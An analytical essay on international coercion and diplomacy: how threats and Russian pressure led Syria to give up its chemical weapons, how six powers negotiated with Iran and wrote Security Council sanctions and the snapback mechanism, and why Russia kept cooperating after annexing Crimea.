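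France does not fit the model either. Voeten places the ally between the superpower and the challenger, but the French government was at least as eager to strike as the American one. In the model, an ally that eager, at 0, would veto every compromise because it would prefer the superpower to act alone. But France voted for the resolution, presumably because Obama had stepped back and an American strike was no longer the alternative. Finally, the model leaves out Syria, although the plan could work only if Assad's government cooperated.

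### Why threats failed to deter Assad but helped to disarm him

Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from acting, while compellence means using one to make someone act, usually by a deadline. Scholars generally expect compellence to be harder, because a leader who gives in does so in public. The reverse happened in Syria, where Obama's warnings of 2012 did not prevent the sarin attack on Ghouta, but Assad gave up most of his stockpile a year later.

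Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf try to explain this in their book *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2025). They examine whether the target believed the threat (credibility), which side had more at stake (motivation), and whether the target could expect to be left alone if it complied (assurance). Knopf illustrates assurance with the economist Thomas Schelling's example that "one more step or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes you won't shoot when they stop.

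In their view, American policy before Ghouta was weak on motivation and assurance. Assad was fighting for survival, whereas the United States was defending a norm. He feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an American air strike. Obama had also called for his removal, so Assad could expect American hostility whether or not he used gas. In a Stanford talk on the same research, Knopf (2019) added that the warnings were unclear about which acts they covered.

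After Ghouta, all three conditions changed. American military preparations made the threat more believable. Russia, alarmed for its ally, told Assad in effect that it could not protect him from an American intervention unless he gave up the weapons. It also offered him continued support if he complied, which Washington could not do. An American promise would have meant little to Assad, because Muammar Gaddafi had surrendered his unconventional weapons and then lost power with NATO's help. Knopf thinks the threat frightened the Russians more than it frightened Assad.

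The success was partial, because Syria kept some nerve agent and later resumed chemical attacks. The three scholars blame what they call the "resolve plus bombs" formula, the habit of talking tough and threatening a few air strikes. In an earlier article, *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), they found that this was not enough to change Syria's calculations about using gas. In their view, Donald Trump made a different mistake by at first giving Assad too much assurance, as he concentrated on the Islamic State and showed little interest in Assad. He then fired about 60 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 after a sarin attack, but never fully restored deterrence.

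The book's explanation may be too flexible. In a review titled *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2026), Chris Quillen, a former American intelligence analyst, objected that having three factors sometimes lets its authors choose whichever one suits the outcome. They can blame a credible threat's failure on a lack of assurance or, if there was plenty of assurance, say that it undercut the threat. Quillen also found some of the reasoning circular, because the book sometimes seems to assume that Assad must have felt threatened whenever he used sarin. Assad used no chemical weapons when rebels closed in on Damascus in late 2024, even though his survival was at stake. The book's epilogue points to the speed of his fall and the weakness of his army, but Quillen still regards the episode as a challenge to the argument about motivation.

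The criticism is fair when applied to prediction. To forecast the next case, an analyst would have to measure each factor before knowing the outcome, and Knopf admits that credibility is hard to judge even while events are happening. Some commentators thought the 2017 strike had restored American credibility, while others dismissed it as a pinprick.

Comparing episodes over time still supports part of the argument. Before Ghouta, Assad had Russian protection but faced no imminent strike, and he kept his chemical weapons. In 2017 the United States did strike, but Russia was not pressing him into a new bargain, and the chemical attacks continued. The threat of force coincided with Russian pressure and a Russian guarantee only in September 2013. These few episodes from one war can't prove that all three were needed, but they are evidence against the view that the threat alone was enough.

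### Coercion or consent?

Syria and Russia maintained that Syria had disarmed by its own choice. In *The Syrian chemical weapons disarmament process in context*, Makdisi and Hindawi attribute the mission's success partly to a legal form that suited both this account and the Western one.

Syria's consent had practical effects. According to an analysis in The Conversation, published as inspectors began their work, Russia would probably not have accepted Resolution 2118 if Syria had not shown willingness beforehand. Syria's consent also reassured other Council members who were sensitive about sovereignty. Once the operation started, the inspectors relied on Syrian officials to show them the sites and bring the chemicals through a war zone to the port, help that bombing could not have secured.

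Earlier disarmament efforts had given the target state less say. Notte describes the international approaches to Iraq from the 1990s, Libya after 2003 and Iran as largely coercive, and attributes Syria's success in insisting that disarmament require its consent to Russian support. Without the threat of American force, Assad would have had little reason to value that requirement.

The threat of force best explains why Syria agreed when it did, while consent helps to explain why the removal of its chemical weapons continued after the threat had faded. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force since 1997, but Syria joined only in September 2013, 24 days after the attack on Ghouta. By early 2014 an American strike looked unlikely, and Russia had rejected Kerry's warning about the delays, yet the shipments continued until the declared stockpile was gone.

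Makdisi and Hindawi also ask whether the Syrian case and the 2015 agreement with Iran marked a turn towards arms control with more room for consent and diplomacy. For Iran, the answer depends partly on how much the prospect of a strike had helped bring the great powers together beforehand.

### The prospect of a strike on Iran

In June 2010 Russia and China voted for Resolution 1929, which tightened UN sanctions on Iran. At the time, Israel seemed more likely than the United States to attack Iran, and the best evidence that this threat affected Russian policy concerns a missile sale.

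In December 2007 Russia signed a contract worth $800 million to supply Iran with the S-300 air-defence system. The missiles would have made Iranian nuclear sites harder to bomb, which gave Israel a reason to attack before the missiles were in place. Michael McFaul, then Obama's adviser on Russia, told Notte that the United States was "obsessed with stopping that delivery". American leaders warned at every meeting in Moscow that a transfer would make an Israeli attack more likely and end any chance of negotiation. Israel also pressed Russia. On a visit in June 2009 its foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, reminded the Russians that Israel could resume arms deliveries to Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia the year before.

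Russia stalled on delivering the S-300 to Iran, and on 22 September 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev banned the delivery by decree. Gary Samore, Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, took the ban as "a nice gift from Moscow". Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, was baffled because the decree cited Resolution 1929, which Russia had negotiated so that it would not cover the S-300. Celeste Wallander, who also worked on Russia for the Obama administration, suggested that Russia wanted to keep Iran vulnerable so that it could argue that nobody needed to attack Iran yet. On this reading, Russia was trying to prevent a strike, much as it did in Syria three years later. Putin lifted the ban in April 2015.

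Notte concludes that fear of escalation and concern about nuclear proliferation together outweighed Russia's commercial interests in Iran. The effect of the fear of escalation is hard to isolate, however, because Russia's relations with Washington were improving at the same time. Obama's "reset" gave Russia hopes of progress on arms control, missile defence and membership of the World Trade Organization. Iran's conduct also mattered. In May 2010 it agreed with Turkey and Brazil to send some of its enriched uranium abroad in return for reactor fuel. According to one Russian official, Moscow was offended that Iran had rejected the same option when Russia proposed it.

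The threat also differed from the one against Syria in 2013, when the United States threatened to carry out the strike itself. In 2009 and 2010 it was mostly warning Russia that Israel might attack Iran, which neither the United States nor Russia wanted. Both therefore had a reason to restrain both Iran and Israel. Their interests overlapped more than they do in Voeten's model, where the superpower can impose its ideal outcome by acting alone.

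The next two years are a better test of whether fear of a strike was enough to move Russia and China. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a diagram at the United Nations to show how far Iran could go in enriching uranium. The Security Council added no sanctions in 2011 or 2012, even after this public threat. The severe new measures of those years, including restrictions on Iranian oil and banks, came from the United States and the European Union.

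Moscow and Beijing may have doubted Netanyahu's threat. Robinson and colleagues point out that a red line on enrichment is especially hard to defend legally, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment and a state may not use force to prevent a future danger of this kind. The Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006 but had not authorised military force to enforce the order. The threat was not empty in the long run, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Another possible reason for the Council's inaction is that American and European sanctions were an easier way to act outside the Council than war. Washington could increase the pressure on Iran without making concessions to win Russian or Chinese votes.

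The argument is weakest for China. China voted for Resolution 1929, as Russia did, but the vote alone does not show why, and the dispute over the S-300 explains only Russia's behaviour. An attack on Iran would have endangered China's oil supplies, so Beijing had a reason to support a diplomatic solution. Its interest in protecting those supplies also gave it a reason to resist sanctions on Iranian oil.

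## How did six rival powers negotiate with Iran as one side?

Britain, France and Germany began the talks with Iran that six powers later conducted together. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group exposed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. In October 2003, a few months after the United States invaded Iraq, the three European countries' foreign ministers travelled to Tehran. According to Chatham House, they wanted to avert American military action as well as deal with the nuclear programme.

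The main dispute was over enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines, called centrifuges, can make lightly enriched uranium for power stations and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Iran said it wanted only reactor fuel and had a right to make it under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Iran promised in Tehran to accept wider inspections, and the three ministers recognised its right to peaceful nuclear energy. Other EU members resented that three countries were handling the talks (Jessen, 2017, *European Diplomacy in the Iran Nuclear Negotiations*). Spain's foreign minister complained of a "directoire of three", and in September 2004 the member states let the three continue on condition that Javier Solana, the EU's foreign-policy chief, took part. Solana later spoke for all six powers.

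Jessen finds that the Europeans struggled to offer Iran enough to secure lasting cooperation. In August 2005 they asked Iran for a binding commitment not to make nuclear fuel, and Iran refused. By then the United States had come to support the talks but was not taking part in them.

The six foreign ministers and Solana met in London on 30 January 2006. They agreed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, should report Iran's case to the Security Council, as the United States had long wanted. They also agreed that the Council should wait for the agency's March meeting before acting, according to the IAEA (2006).

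This understanding nearly collapsed at a dinner in New York on 8 May. Lavrov told Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, that Russia would not accept any threat of UN sanctions. The Russians feared that a failure at the Council could become a pretext for war, as it had over Iraq. The Independent's *How Europe persuaded the US to temper its hostility to Tehran* credits this refusal with forcing the Americans to rethink. On 31 May Rice offered Iran its first talks with the United States in 27 years if it suspended enrichment. The next day, in Vienna, the six agreed on a package of incentives and a list of possible sanctions.

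Each government had reason to join the group. The United States traded so little with Iran that its own sanctions had limited effect, so it needed European companies to withdraw and a Security Council resolution to bind everyone else. The Europeans needed American participation to make their offers worth accepting, and Germany gained a standing that it lacked as a non-member of the Council. Russia and China could have vetoed sanctions without joining, but the United States could still have acted alone. Inside the group, they could weaken a draft resolution before a vote and insist that each round of sanctions come with an offer to negotiate.

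### How the six worked

Nicholas Burns, an American under-secretary of state unrelated to William Burns, described the routine to reporters in October 2006 (Iran Watch, *Press Briefing by R. Nicholas Burns Following the P5+1 Meeting in London*, 2006). The political directors, senior officials ranking just below ministers, met for about four hours. The ministers then joined them, for the seventh time that year. Afterwards, the political directors would continue by videoconference and the ambassadors in New York would start drafting.

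A reporter asked whether the ministers had voted to seek sanctions. Burns replied that there were only six of them around a table with Solana, and that Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, had summed up at the end. The ministers had agreed on a two-page menu of sanctions in June and had promised to choose from it, without saying which items. This kept Russia and China committed to some penalty if Iran refused to suspend enrichment, but it put off the hardest argument, which was over which sanctions to impose.

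Solana negotiated with Iran "on our behalf", as the six ministers put it in a joint statement (U.S. State Department, 2006). Catherine Ashton succeeded him, followed by Federica Mogherini, who took office in late 2014, in the middle of the talks. Ashton stayed on to run them day to day (Iran Times, 2014). Her deputy, Helga Schmid, had to produce the detailed agenda and work plan for the 2012 Baghdad round, according to *The Road to Baghdad* (World Politics Review). The political directors also met among themselves before sessions with Iran, for example in Brussels in June 2014, six days before a new round.

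Because the six powers negotiated through a single EU spokesperson, Iran had fewer chances to extract a better offer from one power and use it against the others. Jessen tested Mogherini's claim that the 2015 agreement was mainly thanks to the European team, and concluded that the Europeans had played an important part but had not provided the main impetus.

Much of that impetus came from direct talks between the United States and Iran. According to the Stimson Center, the two governments met secretly in Oman while Ashton led the public negotiations. Most of the other powers learned of these meetings late, and the talks weakened the mutual reassurance that Jervis had valued in joint negotiation. The group probably stayed together because the United States and Iran could not carry out an agreement alone. The Security Council had to end the UN sanctions, and the EU had to end its own.

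The six later made some of the bilateral bargaining visible to the whole group again. Before a full session at Montreux in March 2015, individual members met Iran separately for three days, but Schmid took part in those meetings, according to the EU diplomatic service (EEAS) in *E3/EU+3 Political Directors and Iran held meeting in Montreux* (2015). However, Carnegie Endowment's *The Iranian Saga* (2014) had described the last phase of the 2014 talks as centred on the United States and Iran, with the others looking on. Esfandiary and Tabatabai wrote for Good Authority that they heard similar views in European capitals, where some officials saw the talks as a trade of interests that left them out.

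### Writing sanctions that Russia and China would accept

In July 2006 Resolution 1696 required Iran to suspend enrichment but imposed no penalty. Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, called it an interim measure and said that any further steps would exclude military force, according to the United Nations' *Statements by National Governments Regarding the Adoption of UN Security Council Resolution* (2006). Iran did not comply, and the six spent the autumn arguing over the first sanctions.

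Britain, France and Germany produced a draft on 24 October. It would have banned all supplies and training that could help Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, frozen the assets of those involved and barred them from travelling. It exempted the power station that Russia was building at Bushehr, but not the fuel for it. The United States wanted harsher measures. According to Security Council Report's *December 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006), Russia struck out the travel ban, asset freeze and training ban on 3 November, leaving little more than a prohibition on nuclear and missile goods. China supported the changes.

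The political directors broke the deadlock in Paris on 5 December by limiting the sanctions to "proliferation sensitive" activities. The Council adopted the result as Resolution 1737 on 23 December. The resolution kept the asset freeze and attached a list of names. It replaced the travel ban with a call for vigilance and a duty to report when listed people travelled. Kerr notes in *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* that the resolution dropped the ban on specialised training and allowed Russia to supply Bushehr with fuel. The Council also promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment.

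The legal wording was also a compromise. In the resolution, the Council cited Article 41 of the Charter, which covers measures short of force, but did not find that Iran's programme was a threat to international peace. Security Council Report's *Update Report No.4* (2006) attributes the omission partly to Russia's concern that such a finding might seem to authorise wider action. In its 2013 resolution on Syria, the Council did the reverse, finding a threat to peace but not invoking Chapter VII. Neither text gave the United States a basis for claiming that the Council had approved force.

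The next three resolutions followed the same course. In May 2007, Security Council Report (2007) expected the Americans and Europeans to push for significant new measures and the Russians and Chinese to prefer small steps, but it was confident that the six would find a common position. The table summarises what each resolution added, based on the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Broadens Iran Sanctions* (2007) and *Security Council Adopts More Iran Sanctions* (2008), and the White House's *Fact Sheet on the new UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran*.

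| Resolution | What it added | What was weak about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1747 (March 2007) | A ban on Iranian arms exports; 28 more officials and entities under sanctions | A draft ban on selling arms to Iran became a call for "vigilance and restraint" over certain weapons |
| 1803 (March 2008) | A travel ban on five people; limits on goods with both nuclear and other uses; cargo inspections | States had only to be vigilant about Iranian banks; inspections had to respect national law and the law of the sea |
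| 1929 (June 2010) | A ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; a ban on work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads; asset freezes on 40 companies; a panel of experts to monitor compliance | Most of the banking measures applied only where a state saw a link to nuclear or missile work |

Russia and China also obtained concessions outside the sanctions. In 2008 they made their support for Resolution 1803 conditional on an improved offer to Iran, and Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, called the resolution and the offer a "package deal". A British diplomat told the Arms Control Association that Iran had rejected the original offer mainly because it did not permit enrichment. The revised offer mostly clarified the benefits and still did not permit enrichment, so it did more to keep the six powers united than to change Iran's answer.

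The largest cuts to proposed sanctions came in 2010. The first American draft of Resolution 1929 would have shut Iran out of international banking and capital markets and closed foreign airspace and waters to its cargo fleets, Fox News reported. Washington also failed to get restrictions on the oil trade or a halt to new investment in Iranian energy, according to a press report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Russia and China were behind some of these cuts, but Britain and Germany had already persuaded the Americans to drop or soften several items, partly because they expected a refusal and partly because they preferred to raise the pressure gradually.

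The Council's ten elected members saw each draft only after the great powers had agreed on most of it. In 2007 Qatar, Indonesia and South Africa proposed amendments to Resolution 1747, but few were adopted. Elected members had some influence in 2008, when Libya, South Africa and Vietnam objected to the cargo inspections and secured the legal limits on them. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2010) found that several elected members in 2010 thought the permanent five might have included them earlier.

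### How national sanctions went further

The American government accepted a weak Resolution 1929 partly because it intended to go further. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Security Council approves new, 'binding' Iran sanctions* reported that Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the day before the vote that the resolution would provide a "legal platform" for states to take much stronger measures. The resolution did not ban oil sales, but it noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear programme. Governments could cite that passage to justify sanctions that the Council had refused to order.

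Russia expected this. On the day of the vote, its foreign ministry said the six had kept "crippling" sanctions out of the text, and it accused partners planning to add their own of placing themselves "above" the Security Council. It threatened to retaliate if American laws penalised Russian companies (Iran Watch, *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson Remarks on United Nations Security Council Resolution*, 2010). The ministry also pointed to a clause under which the resolution did not compel states to go beyond it, though the clause did not forbid them to do so.

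The EU's embargo on Iranian oil took full effect on 1 July 2012. China, the largest buyer, refused to join it. The six powers therefore shared a policy at the UN but followed at least two different policies towards Iran's economy. This made it easier for them to stay united, since Russia and China could support the Security Council's demands without accepting an oil embargo.

### What divided the group over the final agreement

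In November 2013 the six and Iran concluded an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent, the closest it had come to weapons grade, and limited other nuclear work. In return it received partial relief from sanctions while the parties negotiated a final agreement. They missed several deadlines before reaching one in July 2015.

The six dropped the demand, which they had made since 2006, that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran had two chains of 164 centrifuges when the Security Council first imposed sanctions, and about 19,000 by the end of 2014, some 10,000 of them in operation. Russia and China had long emphasised Iran's right to a civilian programme more than the Western powers had. By 2014 the two sides were negotiating over how much enrichment to allow. The Carnegie Endowment reported an American figure of 1,500 centrifuges and a possible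 compromise of 4,500, while Iran wanted to keep all its centrifuges and add more later. The JCPOA allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years, and Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, ended the Council's ban on enrichment.

The Western members also disagreed among themselves. Esfandiary and Tabatabai found that Germany was the most eager to settle and return to the Iranian market, while Britain cared more about nuclear limits than trade. The French government took a hard line that annoyed its partners and French companies hoping for Iranian business.

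The dispute over the timing of sanctions relief was mainly between Iran and the six powers. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted in one step, while the six wanted to tie relief to compliance. The JCPOA gave Iran much of its relief at once, but only after it had removed centrifuges and shipped out or diluted most of its enriched uranium. The IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016, and the main economic sanctions then ended or lapsed together.

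The arms embargo split the group more openly. Russia and China backed Iran's demand that the agreement end the embargo, while the Western powers wanted to keep it. The six agreed that the embargo on conventional arms would expire after five years and the restrictions on missile transfers after eight.

The negotiators could resolve these disputes by adjusting a number or a date. It was harder to compromise on the return of UN sanctions. If Iran cheated, the Security Council would need a new resolution to punish it, and Russia or China would either be able to veto that resolution or not.

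### How snapback got round the veto

The solution was to reverse the question on which the Council would vote. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), an interview with the arms-control specialist Kelsey Davenport, sets out the procedure:

1. Any of the six powers could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, which started a 30-day clock.
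2. If nobody else proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president had to put one forward within ten days of the complaint.
3. Unless the Council adopted that resolution before the 30 days ran out, the old sanctions returned.

Ordinarily a veto can protect an accused state from new sanctions. Under snapback, however, keeping the sanctions lifted required a resolution with nine votes and no veto. The United States, Britain or France could therefore complain and then veto that resolution. A Russian veto would also have brought the sanctions back, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran.

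A complainant might not need a veto, because seven of the fifteen members could defeat the resolution by withholding their support. When the Europeans used the procedure in September 2025, the resolution to preserve the relief won only four votes (UN News, 2025). Germany had the weakest version of the right because it could complain but had no veto and usually no seat on the Council, so it depended on others to defeat the resolution.

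Snapback also removed the argument over proof. After Ghouta, Lavrov had insisted on complete certainty before the Council punished Syria. Resolution 2231 let the complaining state judge whether Iran's failure to meet its commitments was significant, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group critical of the nuclear deal, pointed out in FDD (2020). The JCPOA's own dispute procedure was slower, requiring several stages of discussion before a complaint reached the Council. But once it did, no other member could stop the countdown to renewed sanctions.

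Russia and China gave up, in advance and for ten years, the power to block the return of sanctions on Iran. Permanent members rarely surrender a veto over a future decision, but they limited this concession in several ways. Only the sanctions in the earlier resolutions could return, and Russia and China had already stripped those of measures against oil exports and of any basis for using force. Any new measure would still need an ordinary vote. The right to complain would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The resolution also protected contracts that companies had signed while the relief was in force, provided that the business done under them complied with the agreement and the earlier resolutions.

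Snapback also could not make governments apply the sanctions. Davenport warned in 2025 that Russia and China might not enforce them. The two powers had given up their veto over restoring the sanctions but still had much of their influence over how well they worked.

It is unclear how willingly Russia made the concession. Lavrov said in 2025 that snapback had come out of direct talks between Kerry and the Iranian foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, according to Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov’s remarks and answers to media questions* (2025), and he called it a trap for Iran. His account of its origin is plausible, given how much the United States and Iran settled between themselves. But he was speaking just after Russia had failed to stop the sanctions from returning, and he had reason to disown a mechanism that Russia had voted for in 2015.

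Lavrov also said that Iran accepted snapback because it expected to keep the agreement and could not imagine that the United States would break it. A snapback complaint could restore penalties only against Iran, so if a great power broke its promises, Iran could do little except stop keeping its own.

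## Why did Russia keep cooperating on Iran after annexing Crimea?

The six powers resumed their talks with Iran in Vienna on 18 March 2014, the day Russia annexed Crimea and the day after the first Western sanctions over it. Western diplomats had feared that Iran would exploit the quarrel, but Catherine Ashton's spokesman said he had seen no "negative effect" on the talks, according to The New York Times' *West Sees Unity on Iran Despite Crisis in Ukraine* (2014). A US Treasury official said Washington had never seen Russia's participation as a favour, because Russia had its own interest in preventing Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

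Western governments had reason to say this whether or not they believed it. If they had called Russia's participation a favour, Moscow could have asked for something in return.

Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Russian delegation, raised that possibility hours after the round ended. He said Russia did not want to use the talks to raise the stakes over Ukraine, but would take "retaliatory measures" if the West forced it to, according to Interfax's *Russia against "higher ante" in Iran negotiations because of Ukraine events* (2014). He considered Crimea's return to Russia incomparably more important than the Iranian question. The Associated Press's *Russia: Iran nuke talks may suffer over Ukraine* reported that the warning seemed to surprise Washington. Yet in the same interview Ryabkov agreed with the Treasury official that Russia had a "fundamental" interest of its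 own in the talks.

In July 2014 the United States and the European Union went further, restricting finance and technology for Russian banks, oil companies and arms makers. Russia retaliated by banning Western food, but it took no comparable step in the Iran talks. A year later Obama said that Putin's government had "compartmentalized on this in a way that surprised me" (The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama and Putin*).

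### Help and hedging

Russia took a softer position in the talks than the Western powers did. Diplomats told the Associated Press before the March round that Moscow would accept a larger Iranian enrichment programme than Washington would. Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms-control scholar, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2014 that Russia was not sabotaging the talks. But he said some believed that Russia, which had earlier urged Iran to compromise, had become far more passive.

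Russia was more active outside the talks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia, Iran, and the (Increasingly) Lonely Superpower* is the source for some of the steps below.

| Date | What Russia did | Help or hedge |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Announced a plan to trade goods for about 500,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day | Hedge, though some observers doubted it was feasible |
| November 2014 | Signed a contract for two more reactors in Iran, with six others planned | Some of each |
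| January 2015 | Signed a defence agreement in Tehran | Hedge |
| February 2015 | Offered Iran an advanced air-defence system | Hedge |
| April 2015 | Lifted its ban on delivering S-300 missiles | Hedge |
| July 2015 | Accepted snapback and voted for Resolution 2231 | Help |
| December 2015 | Took in most of Iran's enriched uranium | Help |

The reactor contract is hard to classify. Russia supplies the fuel for the power station it built at Bushehr, so Iran does not need to enrich uranium for it. But Iran could point to the planned reactors as a reason to enrich more.

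Russia's most useful practical contribution was to take Iran's enriched uranium. The JCPOA allowed Iran to keep 300 kilograms of its roughly ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium and required it to dilute the rest or exchange it abroad for natural uranium. In March 2014, Al-Monitor's *Russia not ready to 'retaliate' in Iran talks* (2014) suggested that giving Russia a part in Iran's fuel supply was becoming politically implausible after Crimea. But in December 2015 a ship carried about 11 tonnes of Iranian material to Russia. According to *The Nuclear Deal With Iran* (Arbatov and Sazhin, 2016), the agreement as a whole lengthened the time Iran would need to produce uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

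Arbatov and Sazhin also credit Russia with helping to settle some details of verification and the future of the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which became a research centre. In *Restoring the Effectiveness of the JCPOA*, Batsanov, Chernavskikh and Khlopkov go further and attribute the talks' "phased and reciprocal" approach to Russia. All five are Russian experts writing about Russian diplomacy, though Arbatov and Sazhin say that the United States played the main role in the final stage.

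Putin lifted the S-300 ban on 13 April 2015, eleven days after the negotiators announced the outline of an agreement in Lausanne. Lavrov argued that Russia had imposed the ban voluntarily and that the progress in Lausanne had made it unnecessary. Lifting the ban also helped settle a dispute over the cancelled contract, which Iran had taken to arbitration. The decision put Russia ahead of other suppliers if the talks succeeded and gave Iran the prospect of better defences if they failed. But the missiles did not reach Iran until 2016, after the agreement had taken effect.

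In March 2014, James Jeffrey, a former American ambassador to Iraq, considered how Putin might obstruct the nuclear talks. In *What If the Ukraine Crisis Affects the Iran File?* (Jeffrey, 2014), he wrote that Putin could tell Iran how far the other powers would go, oppose every tough demand, make a separate nuclear deal, revive the sale of air-defence missiles, or even station token Russian troops at important sites in Iran. Russia openly did only one of these things, reviving the missile sale. Nobody can rule out that it also told Iran privately how far the other powers would go, because that would have left little public trace.

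Al-Monitor thought Russia could not easily have wrecked the talks, which would make its restraint weaker evidence of its motives. Its veto was of little use while nobody was proposing new UN sanctions, and vetoing an agreement that Iran wanted would have harmed Russia's own interests. As one of six powers negotiating with Iran, it could slow the others down but not stop them from reaching a deal. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, pointed out that the most painful sanctions were American and European, and that Russia could not dismantle them (Ploughshares Fund's *Will the Crisis in Ukraine Damage Negotiations with Iran?*). These limits help explain why Russia did not obstruct the talks, but not why it helped.

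### What Russia received in 2010

Russia had last made a difficult choice about Iran in 2010, when it voted for Resolution 1929. Fear of war was one reason for that vote. In Potter and Bidgood's *End of an Era* (2021), Notte also points to the shock Russian officials felt in September 2009 when they learned that Iran had been building the Fordow plant in secret. Russia also hoped for something from Washington in return.

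The clearest side payment (a concession on another matter to win a state's consent) was sanctions relief for Russian companies. In March 2010 the United States lifted sanctions on Glavkosmos, a Russian space organisation punished over Iran's missile programme. In May, less than three weeks before the vote, it lifted sanctions on four more Russian entities. The American press called this a last-ditch effort to secure Russia's support. Russian negotiators also crossed out the names of Iranian targets with links to their government, but this weakened the resolution itself, so it was not a side payment.

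Missile defence is a more doubtful case. On 17 September 2009 Obama dropped a plan to base interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, which Russia had long opposed. Eight days later Medvedev criticised Iran sharply, possibly in return. But he had already said on 15 September that sanctions were sometimes necessary, and he had learned about Fordow between Obama's announcement and his own criticism. An American official who worked on the resolution told Notte that he had never heard anyone offer Russia such a deal.

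Notte concludes that Russia was counting on what the political scientist Robert Keohane called diffuse reciprocity, in which a government does a favour and expects roughly equal treatment later, without agreeing in advance what it will get or when. Keohane contrasted this with specific reciprocity, in which each side gives something of equal value in an agreed order.

By the summer of 2014 Russia could expect little of this kind, since the West was adding sanctions on it rather than lifting them. It still stayed in the talks, which suggests that its cooperation did not depend on American goodwill. The comparison with 2010 is imperfect because Russia's task had also become easier. In 2010 the United States had asked it to help punish Iran, a partner, whereas in 2014 and 2015 it was helping to negotiate the sanctions relief that Iran wanted.

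### Six possible motives

American officials usually said that Russia did not want Iran to have the bomb. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, added that Russia wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small and worried about its own Muslim population (Wilner, in *Iran talks continue in Vienna, but now they're on Russian terms*). In the Russian foreign ministry, the non-proliferation department usually prevails over the department that handles other relations with Iran. But many Russian officials doubted that Iran had the expertise to turn its uranium into a weapon. According to Arbatov and Sazhin, senior officials explained their support for the JCPOA by talking about preventing a war and expanding cooperation with Iran, and did not mention strengthening the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia was also among the more lenient negotiators on enrichment, whereas one would expect it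 to have been among the stricter if the bomb had been its main worry. But it may have thought that moderate limits and good inspections were enough.

Fear of war is more consistent with what the officials said. Medvedev had told CNN in 2009 that an attack on Iran would be "the worst thing that can be imagined", with refugees and reprisals across the region. Arbatov (2014), in *The Ukrainian Crisis and Iranian Negotiations*, expected that if the talks failed, a new war would probably start in the Persian Gulf and Russia would suffer from it too. Jeffrey, however, noted that instability in the Gulf would raise the price of Russian oil and gas. The fear-of-war explanation would be weaker if Russia had made an attack more likely while the outcome of the talks was still open. Lifting the S-300 ban might have done so, since American officials had long warned that a delivery could provoke Israel,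 but Russia waited until an agreement was in sight and delivered the missiles later.

Commercial gain is a weaker explanation than the list of contracts suggests. Russia's trade with Iran had shrunk to about $1.6 billion in 2013, and Russian companies hoped that an end to sanctions would bring orders for reactors, railways and arms. But oil and gas made up nearly 70 per cent of Russia's exports and provided half of federal revenue. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports from 2.4 million barrels a day to about one million, and lifting them would push prices down. On these figures, Russia probably expected to lose more from cheaper oil than it would gain from new contracts. The state nuclear and arms companies stood to gain whatever happened to the budget. Their interests help to explain the hedging, but they are a poor explanation for why the government as a whole wanted an agreement.

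Russia may have cooperated for the sake of status, though this motive is easier to support with quotations than to test. Pifer thought it "very important to the Russians to be seen at the table", and that an attack on Iran would signal that Russia did not matter. Frolov (2015), in *Why Obama and Putin Are Tied to Each Other*, wrote that Moscow used the renewed contacts with Obama to present the two countries as equals with a special responsibility for world security, and Ukraine as a minor disagreement. Russian leaders resented the secret American talks with Iran in Oman but stayed in the group anyway, which is some evidence against the status motive. But they would have lost their seat by leaving. A power that wants attention can also get it by causing trouble, so status alone does not predict whether Russia would help or obstruct.

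Russia may also have wanted to avoid isolation, but a general wish for contact cannot explain why cooperation on Iran outlasted other joint work. The other members of the Group of Eight had suspended Russia in March 2014, and the Iran talks were among the few places where its diplomats still worked with Western colleagues. If avoiding isolation was the main reason, Russia would probably have protected other joint work too, and at first it did. Hudson Institute's *Russia and US Can't Let Nukes Become a Victim of Ukraine Crisis* (2015) describes American and Russian cooperation in 2014 on nuclear security, North Korea and the removal of dangerous material from Kazakhstan and Poland. But by 2016 Arbatov and Sazhin were calling Iran a "unique exception" to Russian policy, which had turned against new arms-reduction talks and stricter nuclear safeguards.

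Russia's remaining motive was to avoid being sidelined by Iran and the United States. An agreement would make Iran less dependent on Russia, which gave Russia a reason to delay one. But open obstruction would have angered Iran, which badly wanted sanctions relief and already distrusted Russia over the cancelled missiles. It might also have pushed Iran to settle with the United States without Russian help. Russia's arms and reactor offers of 2014 and 2015 make sense as an attempt to secure its position before Western companies returned.

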